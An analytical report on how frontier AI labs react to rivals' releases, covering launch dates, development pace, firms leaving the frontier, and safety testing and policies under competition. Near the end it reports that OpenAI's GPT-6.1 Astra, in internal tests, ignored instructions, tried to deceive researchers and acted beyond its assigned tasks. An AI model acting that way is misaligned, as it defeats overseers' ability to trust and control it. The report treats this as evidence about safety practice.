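Fable 5.1 also came out at the beginning of September, too close to GPT-6 Astra to have prompted OpenAI to build a model in response. *'New and Improved' in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google* (Parekh, 2026) described all three labs as launching or previewing upgrades in the same week. Launches can cluster like this by chance, which is easy to mistake for labs responding to one another. By Segreto's count, flagship releases in the first half of 2026 were eight days apart on average. If launches came at random at that rate, about three weeks a year would contain three or more.

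Later that month, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra despite rivals' recent releases, because the model didn't meet the company's standards. OpenAI might have waited longer without those releases, but competition doesn't always decide a launch date, even at a company that declares code reds.

### How strong the evidence is

The cases that become public probably exaggerate how often a release moves a rival's launch, because reporters cover a leaked memo declaring a code red but not a manager's decision to carry on as planned. They have linked OpenAI's code reds to only a few of the 67 flagship releases that Segreto counted. Some responses may stay secret, especially when a lab moves a date it never announced. But the only launch here with a dated public schedule, o3-mini, is also the one that most clearly stayed on time.

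In the table, evidence is strong if it includes a dated plan or a change that the company confirmed. It is moderate if it relies on leaked documents or insiders but leaves the original date uncertain, and weak if it relies mainly on timing or rumour. Each grade applies to what its row describes, even if the date didn't move or moved later.

| Release and possible response | Days between launches | Effect on the launch date | What the lab launched | Evidence |
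|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, then Bard | 111 | Possibly a few months earlier, possibly little change | A new product using an existing model | Moderate |
| R1, then o3-mini | 11 | No visible change | A model finished before R1 came out | Strong |
| R1, then deep research | 13 | Unknown | A new product using an existing model | Weak |
| Gemini 3, then GPT-5.2 | 23 | Probably earlier, by less than three weeks; OpenAI denies it | A model finished before the code red | Moderate |
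| Gemini 3, then OpenAI's advertising and other projects | Not applicable | Later; Altman set an eight-week pause for side projects | Postponed products | Strong |
| Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 | 30 | Later, at the government's request | A finished model, first to selected partners | Strong |
| Fable 5.1, then GPT-6 Astra | A few at most | Unknown | A model built before Fable 5.1 came out | Weak |

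## Whether rivals' development speeds up, slows or stops

OpenAI had already built GPT-5.2 when Google released Gemini 3, so Google's release could change little about GPT-5.2 except its release date. Any effect on OpenAI's development speed would appear later, in models it had not yet begun to train. Outsiders can't observe that work, but they can track how capable each lab's models are at release.

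### The pace of progress since 2022

Epoch AI's index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and early 2025, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by about 6 points a year. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the overall pace changed in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

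METR (2026) measures progress by the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Epoch AI dates the acceleration on this measure to October 2024.

Neither date comes soon after ChatGPT, R1 or Gemini 3. April 2024 was more than a year after ChatGPT and nine months before R1.

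ChatGPT's effect is the hardest to test, because Epoch AI considers its scores for models from before 2023 very uncertain, which leaves no reliable baseline. Some of the acceleration in 2024 could also be a delayed effect of ChatGPT, because it led investors to pay for chips and data centres, which take a year or more to order and build.

The best score in Epoch AI's data kept rising at about the same rate after the releases of R1 and Gemini 3. It rose by about 13 points a year between the first reasoning models and the last record before Gemini 3, and by 13 points a year from Gemini 3 to mid-August 2026. The second rate is faster, at 17 points a year, if the period ends with Fable 5 in June, but that leaves out the following weeks, in which no model beat Fable 5.

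METR's measure isn't enough to determine whether rivals' development speeds up, slows or stops. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable, and it gives no results for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, for a largely overlapping set of models.

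### Each rival before and after

A response by followers might not show up in the industry's best score, so the table looks at each rival's own best score. It uses Epoch AI's data to show how much that score rose in the year before and the year after R1, and in the nine months on either side of Gemini 3.

| Lab | Year before R1 | Year after R1 | Nine months before Gemini 3 | Nine months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
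| OpenAI | 16 | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16 | 13 | 16 |
| Google | 18 | 18 | Not a rival | Not a rival |
| Alibaba | 16 | 16 | 11 | 12 |
| Meta | 15 | 4 | 4 | 22 |
| DeepSeek | Not a rival | Not a rival | 5 | 10 |
| xAI | No early score | No early score | 16 | 9 |

R1 did not speed up rival labs in general. Only Anthropic's scores rose more in the year after R1 than in the year before, and the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, which is several points either way for many models.

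The results for Gemini 3 look more like a response, since most rivals gained more afterwards, but they depend heavily on the timing of individual releases. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, one day after the earlier period begins. If the period had begun a day later, Anthropic's gain before Gemini 3 would have been 5 points instead of 13, and its progress would have appeared to accelerate dramatically. Meta's figures are even more misleading, because it released no major model for a year and then a much better one.

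Intervals between releases are a poor guide to the speed of development for the same reason. In the year before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic beat its own best score about every 120 days, by 5 points each time. Over the following year it did so about every 69 days, by fewer than 3 points. Its launches came nearly twice as often, but its scores rose by 14 points a year instead of 15.

Models now hold the top position only briefly. GPT-4 held it for about a year, and no later model has held it for much longer than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives the typical stay since then as seven weeks and counts 17 changes. That count makes the race between labs look closer than it has been, because in Epoch AI's data to August 2026, eight of the 17 changes were one OpenAI model replacing another, and only nine moved the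 lead to a different lab.

### Why a break would not settle the cause

Even a clear acceleration after a release could have several explanations, such as a new method that every lab adopts. Epoch AI can't say which change in method caused the acceleration in 2024. Within a few months, labs began letting models reason at length, used more computing power to answer each question and relied more on training by trial and error.

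Cheaper and more plentiful computing power also speeds up every lab at once. Epoch AI has long estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grows four- or fivefold a year. Labs commit to much of it well in advance. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, the day after R1 came out, but their work on it must have begun well before R1's release.

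Releases can also bring money to the whole industry. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 frontier releases by five labs. From release day through the fifth trading day after it, the American companies whose share prices were most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by an average of 1.7 percentage points, or 0.9 points after adjusting for other common influences on share prices. If a release makes investors keener on AI, every lab may find it easier to raise money, including labs that feel no pressure from the release.

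Investors don't always predict correctly how labs will respond. After DeepSeek released R1, the chipmaker NVIDIA lost 17 percent of its value in one day, because investors thought labs would need fewer chips if they could train models so cheaply. But demand for AI chips did not fall over the next 18 months, as Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Cheaper models led people to use AI more.

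*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) compared what companies in general actually spent in the three financial quarters to mid-2026 with what they spent in the same quarters a year earlier. Companies moderately more exposed to AI (by one standard deviation) spent about 10 percent more on equipment and buildings than companies that had started from the same level. Their research spending didn't clearly differ after accounting for industry and other characteristics. Much of the investment in AI may therefore pay for capacity to serve customers, which would not speed up the next model.

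Industry totals can also accelerate when no single company does. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it grew.

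AI-assisted research is the hardest of these causes to separate from a response to Gemini 3, because their timing overlaps. AP (2026) reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, when Gemini 3 came out. The figure is from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anyone who simply compared Anthropic's speed before and after Gemini 3 would attribute the whole increase to Google's release, including any part due to AI-assisted research.

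METR's researchers instead tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. They thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025, so pressure from Gemini 3 could have played some part then. Their estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other labs' models.

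Releases can contribute to these causes. If ChatGPT's release led investors to fund the whole industry, the extra money was an effect of that release, even though every lab got some of it. A study that subtracted everything the labs had in common would miss this effect, and would measure only how much a release speeds up the rivals it threatens beyond its effect on all labs.

### Studies that come close

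*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) comes closest to measuring how labs respond to being behind. It uses ratings of 12 developers' models from LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A 10-point wider gap to the best rival in a category, such as coding or creative writing, was followed by 4.8 points more improvement in the developer's next releases. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

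The gap between the leading model and the one ranked tenth also shrank by 53 percent between July 2024 and September 2026, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader more than doubled. If discouraged followers had generally pulled back, the gap would have widened and fewer developers would have been close to the leader.

But Raman and colleagues can't tell whether a leader's release makes followers work harder. They compare developers within the same category and quarter, when nearly all of them face the same leader. If the leader's score jumps, every follower's gap widens by the same amount, so the comparison largely removes that change and leaves the differences in how weak each developer is in that category. Accordingly, they found that developers improved most where they were weak, not where a rival was unusually strong. A lab may find its worst category the easiest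 to improve, or it could be moving effort from its strong categories to its weak ones without developing any faster overall.

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, studied a single release, Meta's introduction of the language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Meta shared the model's weights with researchers. Habibi compared the activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers outside Meta with that of 4,800 programmers who worked on unrelated software, using data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140 percent relative to the programmers', depending on the method and the period.

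The researchers had already been getting busier before LLaMA, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after it. Habibi therefore repeated the comparison using only the days before GPT-4 and still found an increase, though a smaller one. Shortening the period doesn't remove the effect of ChatGPT, which was drawing people into language-model research at the time and affected the unrelated software much less. Contributions to public projects rose mainly among academics and not noticeably among researchers in industry. The study is good evidence that people do more research when they get a model they can modify, but weak evidence about what Google or OpenAI did.

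### A design that could separate the causes

Nobody has published an event study of how frontier releases affect rival labs' development. Such a study could follow how much computing power each lab devotes to each ability every month. Here is one way to set it up:

$$y_{i,k,t} = a_{i,k} + b_{i,t} + c_{k,t} + \delta R_{i,k,t} + \text{error}.$$

Here $y$ is the logarithm of the computing power that lab $i$ uses to improve ability $k$ in month $t$. $R$ is 1 in the months after a rival's release overtakes the lab in that ability, and 0 otherwise. $a$ accounts for the computing power the lab usually uses to improve that ability. $b$ accounts for anything that affects the whole lab that month, such as new investment, and $c$ for anything that affects the same ability at every lab that month, such as a new method. $\delta$ is the effect of the release.

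Suppose Alder releases an image generator that beats Birch's. Over the next three months, Birch uses 40 percent more computing power for images and 10 percent more for coding. A third lab, Cedar, which already has a better image generator than Alder's, uses 15 percent more for images and 10 percent more for coding. Birch's image work grows by 30 percentage points more than its coding work, and Cedar's by 5 points more, so the release accounts for roughly 25 points of Birch's increase.

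This comparison would exaggerate the increase if Birch took the chips for its image generator from its coding team, and Birch might not be developing any faster overall. The study would therefore also need to compare labs' total research spending, for example between labs close behind Alder and labs far behind. That would separate the release's effect from the effects of other events less well, because investors may also treat the two groups differently.

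The choice of releases also matters, because a release should change a rival's plans most when it is a surprise. To measure surprise, the researchers would need a forecast made beforehand. Gemini 3 scored about a point below what Epoch AI's trend line predicts for the best model at that date, though the line also uses later data. OpenAI's surprise may have been that Google had made the model, or that so many people used it.

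Releases also come so close together that their effects overlap. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) calculated that a researcher starting on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10 days for the next model in its selection. To separate the effects, researchers would need dozens of releases, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, and there are still only a handful of frontier labs to study.

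The biggest obstacle is getting the data, because public scores are too irregular, as Anthropic's one-day difference shows. The study would need monthly records of computing power and staff for each project, scores for unreleased models, and the start date of each training run, so that it could leave out models already in training. These records would have to start at least a year before the first release to show whether rivals were already speeding up.

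METR obtained some data of this kind from Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An outside body would probably have to collect the records from several labs and publish only the combined result.

### Companies that stopped trying

Several companies gave up building frontier models in 2024, and the reasons they gave mostly concern money. Preemption would instead mean that they quit after a leader's release convinced them they could no longer win.

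Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi, raised $1.3 billion in 2023. On 7 March 2024 it released Inflection-2.5 and said the model came close to GPT-4. Twelve days later Microsoft announced it had hired two of Inflection's founders, and most of the staff followed. The company turned to selling AI services to businesses, and its new chief executive later said it was no longer trying to build the next generation of frontier models. GPT-4 was a year old by then, so it can hardly have been a sudden shock. Inflection had a good model but no good way to earn money from it, and Microsoft offered its leaders far more computing power.

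Adept, which was building AI agents, lost its chief executive and several other founders to Amazon that June. The company said its original plan would have required it to focus heavily on raising money for large models. The problem was mainly cost, but rivals contribute to that cost because a start-up has to spend more to stay competitive each time the leaders train a larger model, even if no single release makes it quit.

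Other companies' models had a more direct role at Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. When Google hired its founders in August 2024, Character.AI said it would rely more on outside models because so many good ones had become available. Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1, its best model at the time, ten days before the announcement. That was probably too late to have affected the deal, but earlier open models may well have affected it. Using other companies' models let Character.AI concentrate on its own product, which was a reason to use them even if it thought it could catch up with the leaders.

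At about the same time, the German company Aleph Alpha shifted towards software that helps governments and firms use AI. Its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that having a European language model was no longer enough to make a business. Of the four explanations, his sounds most like a discouraged follower's, but he was describing a crowded market rather than one decisive release.

A lab can also slow or stop development because its founders leave for a richer company. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI might have raised more money and continued if their leaders had stayed. But the leaders may have left because they thought their companies couldn't win, and the public announcements don't show whether that was the reason.

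### Chinese start-ups after DeepSeek

The Chinese start-up 01.AI probably stopped training large models from scratch because of cost, rather than because of a rival's release. By March 2025 it had stopped and was selling business services built on DeepSeek's models. But its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, had already said in early January that 01.AI would no longer chase the largest models, and had moved some of its researchers to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. This was before DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. DeepSeek-V3 had come out on 26 December, but a company could hardly have planned such an arrangement in the week or two after that. R1 may have made the decision final and given 01.AI something to sell.

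Baichuan, another start-up, narrowed its work to medicine. Moonshot responded to the same competition by spending less on advertising its chatbot and concentrating on its models. Its Kimi K2, released in July 2025, scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, about 7 points behind the best model. A year later, Kimi K3 scored 157, about 5 points behind. As Lambert observed, some Chinese labs started building large models only after DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek's release therefore seems to have led some companies to stop developing models, others to change their focus and others to start.

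Moonshot's success may now be making it harder for other Chinese labs to raise money. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, around the release of Kimi K3, shares in Zhipu AI fell by 35 percent and shares in MiniMax by 17 percent. Shares in Alibaba, which develops models but also has other large businesses, fell by less than 1 percent. Taboga cautions that chip stocks were falling at the same time and that fighting between the United States and Iran had resumed. If the release did cause part of the fall, it also made it more expensive for those labs to fund research by selling shares. A rival lab could then slow down because its investors had lost confidence, even if its executives were determined to continue.

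### Meta's missing year

Meta fell much further behind than Moonshot but kept developing models. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had a disappointing reception, and its best score was 133, nearly 12 points below the leader's. Meta had also announced a larger version, Behemoth, but delayed it after engineers struggled to improve it enough, according to press reports that May. Meta released no other major model until Muse Spark on 8 April 2026.

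R1 clearly got Meta's attention. The Information reported in January 2025 that Meta had set up several teams to work out how DeepSeek had made such a good model so cheaply. There is much less reason to think R1 caused Behemoth's delay. Behemoth seems to have been late because of a failure of research or management that left it not good enough, although rivals' models determined how good it had to be.

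Meta responded by spending more. In June 2025 it paid about $14 billion for almost half of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI division. It also offered researchers at other labs very high pay to join. Meta's Muse Spark scored 153, 6 points behind the leader, so Meta had halved the gap in a year when it seemed to outsiders to have stopped.

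Meta could afford this because of its advertising business. The companies that left the frontier mostly depended on investors, who had to believe that the next model would pay for itself. In the race models, a follower is most likely to quit when staying in is expensive and the prize is small. Its distance from the leader matters because a larger gap lowers the expected prize. Inflection claimed to be close to GPT-4 and left anyway, while Meta was far behind and stayed. A follower's access to money therefore seems to matter at least as much as its distance from the leader.

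Followers can also continue at a slower pace. The French company Mistral released Medium 3 in May 2025, when it was about 12 points behind the leader, and Medium 3.5 in April 2026, when it was about 19 behind. These are mid-sized models, so Mistral's best work may have been closer to the leader. But on these scores it gained about 7 points in a year while the leaders gained 15. That is more like the discouraged follower in Grossman and Shapiro's race than the one that quits.

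## Safety testing and safety promises under competition

There is less evidence about labs' safety effort than about their launch dates, because labs announce launches but mostly keep their test schedules private. The evidence comes from leaks, written safety policies and a few public decisions to hold a model back. Very little of it connects a change in safety effort to a particular release by a rival.

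### Google's faster reviews

The best-documented connection is between ChatGPT and Google's review process. In January 2023, about seven weeks after ChatGPT came out, The New York Times described an internal Google presentation about releasing AI products sooner. According to the presentation, Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take. It had set up a fast track, the Green Lane, which pushed the employees who check whether technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly. Google also planned to find ways for product teams to do their own reviews.

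Altman responded publicly that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He promised that OpenAI would "continually decrease the level of risk we are comfortable taking" as its models became more powerful.

Google's presentation was about accepting a different level of risk as well as saving time, so the plan went beyond shortening the queue, which can speed up reviews without making them less careful. A team that wants to launch its product also has a reason to review it leniently. The Times report is therefore good evidence that Google planned to relax its standards, and the code red leaves little doubt that competition was the reason. The report is weaker evidence of what Google did next, because a plan doesn't show how long reviews took afterwards or how many products the reviewers turned down.

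### How long OpenAI tested its models

OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. By April 2025 it was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, according to a Financial Times report that City AM summarizes in *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that they also described fewer resources and less thorough work. One current tester said OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

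City AM links the shorter tests to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI, but this is an inference from the timing. Competition seems a reasonable general explanation, but R1 can't have caused the original drop from months to days, because OpenAI had already tested GPT-4o in about a week.

GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety testing into about a week to meet the launch date. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to launch before the conference, and safety staff worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results. An analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. OpenAI told the Post that it hadn't cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff.

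If the Journal's sources were right, competition shortened the tests of GPT-4o because OpenAI wanted to launch the model before an event Google had scheduled. Since OpenAI was not responding to a model Google had already released, anyone who looked only at the weeks after rivals' releases would miss this case.

The reported times also measure different things. GPT-4's six months covered the whole testing period, while a tester who gets five days may be one of several groups working one after another. OpenAI's releases had become more frequent too, so each model was a smaller step from the last, but this doesn't explain the whole drop in testing time. At 2025's average gap of 52 days between flagship releases, OpenAI made about seven a year. A week of testing for each adds up to seven weeks a year, far less than the six months GPT-4 alone received.

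Automation could also explain some of the shorter testing. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and had built automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still do slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measured the right things. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* points out that OpenAI published the update soon after the reports of shorter testing. OpenAI therefore had an interest in presenting the change as progress.

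OpenAI's full policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires every model it covers to take automated tests before launch, with scores fixed in advance as warning signs. OpenAI runs the tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker might get around the refusals. A group of senior safety staff then reviews the results. If no score crosses its warning level, the group may clear the model without a more in-depth assessment.

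Suppose Birch used to spend eight weeks on testing, and software now does six weeks of that work overnight. Birch can cut its testing to two weeks without losing anything. If Alder then releases a better model and Birch cuts the remaining two weeks to four days, it has reduced its safety effort. An outsider who knew only that testing had fallen from eight weeks to four days couldn't tell how much of the cut was due to better software.

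Some problems take time to find however good the software is. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI's own examples of deep dives include laboratory studies of biological risks, which take more than a few days. Automation may therefore have replaced much of the routine testing, but it is unlikely to have replaced everything testers did in six months. If competition led OpenAI to release models more often, it was also part of the reason OpenAI needed faster tests.

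A strict timetable can also reduce the quality of testing. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and that the extra days had produced better results. It then extended the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushed work. Counting rounds would make this change look like a cut in safety effort, although the company was trying to make each round more thorough.

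### Late and missing safety reports

Labs usually publish a safety report, known as a system card or model card, when they release a major model. In 2025 several of these reports were late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its card in late August, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized its absence. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model.

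OpenAI's policy covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, but it covers smaller updates only if they turn out to be unexpectedly capable. Because OpenAI itself decides which models count as frontier models, it also controls which ones get a report.

A lab may test a model on time and still publish its safety report late. Google said it had safety-tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. The delay still matters because, until the report is out, outsiders can't check what the lab tested or whether the results justified a launch.

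Competition is only an inferred cause in all of these cases. Deep research comes closest to showing a link with a rival's release. OpenAI launched it 13 days after R1, and it may have been one of the releases that Altman promised to bring forward. OpenAI published the tool's system card on 25 February 2025, 23 days after the launch. But it had at first offered the tool only to subscribers on its most expensive plan, and it published the card as it gave more people access, so it may have planned that timing from the start.

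Publishing a safety report on time has since become a weaker sign of voluntary effort, because a lab that would have skipped the report in 2025 may publish it in 2026 because the law requires it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that sets out how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's AI rules.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Many labs have a written policy on dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the features these policies tend to share, including conditions under which a lab would halt development. Three of the policies also link the lab's safeguards to what other labs do.

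| Policy | Condition | What the lab may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI rigorously confirms this | May change its own requirements, within limits |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No specific event | May make its own use of the policy depend on whether other labs adopt similar ones |
| Anthropic, 2026: clear lead | Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | Must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
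| Anthropic, 2026: careful rivals | Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case | Must match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic, 2026: better methods | A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but needn't delay |

OpenAI argues that a rival's careless release raises the risk to everyone and limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. For example, if anyone can get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing the same request. Before lowering a safeguard, OpenAI must judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

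Critics thought the clause would encourage the behaviour it was meant to guard against. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes several of them, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Tegmark saw the change as part of a race to the bottom.

The limits in the clause would slow such a race but not prevent it. Suppose that on a ten-point scale, Alder's safeguards rate 9 and Birch's rate 8, and a third lab, Cedar, releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 4. If Alder and Birch both had OpenAI's clause, each could weaken its safeguards to just above 4. They couldn't go lower unless Cedar did, so the least careful lab would set the minimum for the others.

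The test of overall risk may not restrain labs much either. Suppose Cedar's model creates a 10 percent chance of disaster, and each additional lab that relaxes its safeguards adds one percentage point. Each of these labs could reasonably call its own contribution small, but if five of them relaxed their safeguards, the risk would rise to 15 percent.

There is no sign that OpenAI has used the clause, which would require a public announcement. When severe hacking risk became an issue with its own model Astra in August 2026, OpenAI tightened its safeguards. But the policy also has the safety group consider the risk from other companies' models, and how well those companies protect them, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI doesn't have to announce it if this affects the decision, so a rival's careless release could influence a launch without anyone outside the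 company knowing.

Google DeepMind's wording is vaguer than OpenAI's. Its 2025 policy described the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because one lab's precautions would protect society only if the others took similar ones. The clause has no specific trigger and doesn't require an announcement, so an outsider couldn't tell whether Google had acted on it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

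Anthropic's clauses replaced a stronger promise, which the company dropped in February 2026. Under its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic would pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, regardless of what other labs were doing. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

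Anthropic gave competition as a reason for weakening its safety pledge. One executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. These statements don't mention a particular release, so they show that competition in general weakened the pledge, not that any one model did.

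The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues in more detail that if one lab paused while careless rivals kept going, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the paused lab would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the promise without having lost a lead because of it.

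The clauses about a clear lead and careful rivals apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. A model would qualify if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the definition met if the overall rate of AI progress doubled, plausibly in large part because of AI's own contribution to research, and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further.

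Under the clear-lead clause, a rival's release could directly remove a safety obligation. Suppose Anthropic is far ahead and is delaying a model because it can't yet show that the model is safe. If a rival then releases a comparable model, Anthropic no longer has a significant lead and its duty to delay ends. The clause follows the logic of *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a leader could be careful without risking its lead only while no one was close behind.

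The clause about careful rivals resembles the cooperation in Fudenberg and Koh's model, since Anthropic promises restraint if the others show it too. But the clause requires strong evidence about every competitor with such a model, so one careless or secretive lab would keep it from applying. In a close race with such a lab, neither clause would require Anthropic to delay. This is probably both the most likely situation and the most dangerous.

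Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even when its policy doesn't require it, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to do so. That freedom is useful if its executives are cautious, but it gives rivals less assurance than a promise would. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lab willing to stop often raced anyway because it doubted that its rival would stop. An unconditional pledge from Anthropic could have reduced that doubt, but only if rivals believed Anthropic would keep it when doing so became expensive, and the revision suggests they would have had reason to question that.

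Other parts of the new policy require more than before. Anthropic must publish regular reports on the risks of its models, seek outside reviews of those reports, and show the unredacted versions to at least 200 employees. It must also publish safety goals, which it says are not firm commitments, and grade its own progress. The revision gave outsiders more information about Anthropic's safety work but weakened the company's obligation to stop.

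Anthropic hasn't reported that any of the three clauses has taken effect, but the clear-lead clause may be close to doing so. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that Anthropic's development roughly doubled in speed in the year to October 2026, which is close to the doubling in Anthropic's definition. However, Anthropic would have to compare its progress with the fastest rate reached without much help from AI, which isn't necessarily the rate of a year earlier.

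### Models that labs held back or made weaker

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its work under the policy that critics had attacked. It said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's policy requires extra safeguards for such a model during development.

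OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. OpenAI also moved research into more isolated computer systems, which it said caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It expanded its automated monitoring, which used roughly 20 units of computing power for every 100 used to run the monitored models.

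Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its development over safety. It came two months after Anthropic released Fable 5, when OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to hurry. Rivals' releases therefore did not stop the company from applying an expensive rule. But the pause also followed a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that involved OpenAI's systems. OpenAI said the measures weren't a direct reaction to the attack but acknowledged that it had made them more urgent. Without the attack, the company might have been less strict.

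The launch delay was modest. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI's warning and two days after its *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating. OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards instead of withholding it.

OpenAI's decision not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned is stronger evidence that safety tests can stop a launch. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Beaumont described the decision as a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI would not release the model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

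A company has little to gain commercially from admitting that its new model tries to deceive people, so this evidence deserves more weight than a general assurance about safety. OpenAI may have benefited politically, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The cost was also smaller than for a completely new model. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and could keep selling it, so it lost perhaps a month or two of sales of an improved version.

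OpenAI also began to ask for more evidence of safety before training continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the GPT-6.1 decision became public, argues that labs should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run based on trial and error. It calls the most rigorous form of this documentation an aspiration. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. This is the opposite of what one would expect if competition always reduced safety effort, but OpenAI has not published the original launch dates that would show how long the delays were.

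A lab may delay a release for reasons other than its own caution. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the American government had security concerns about GPT-5.6. Counting the model's staggered release as safety effort by OpenAI would credit the company for a decision that officials had largely made.

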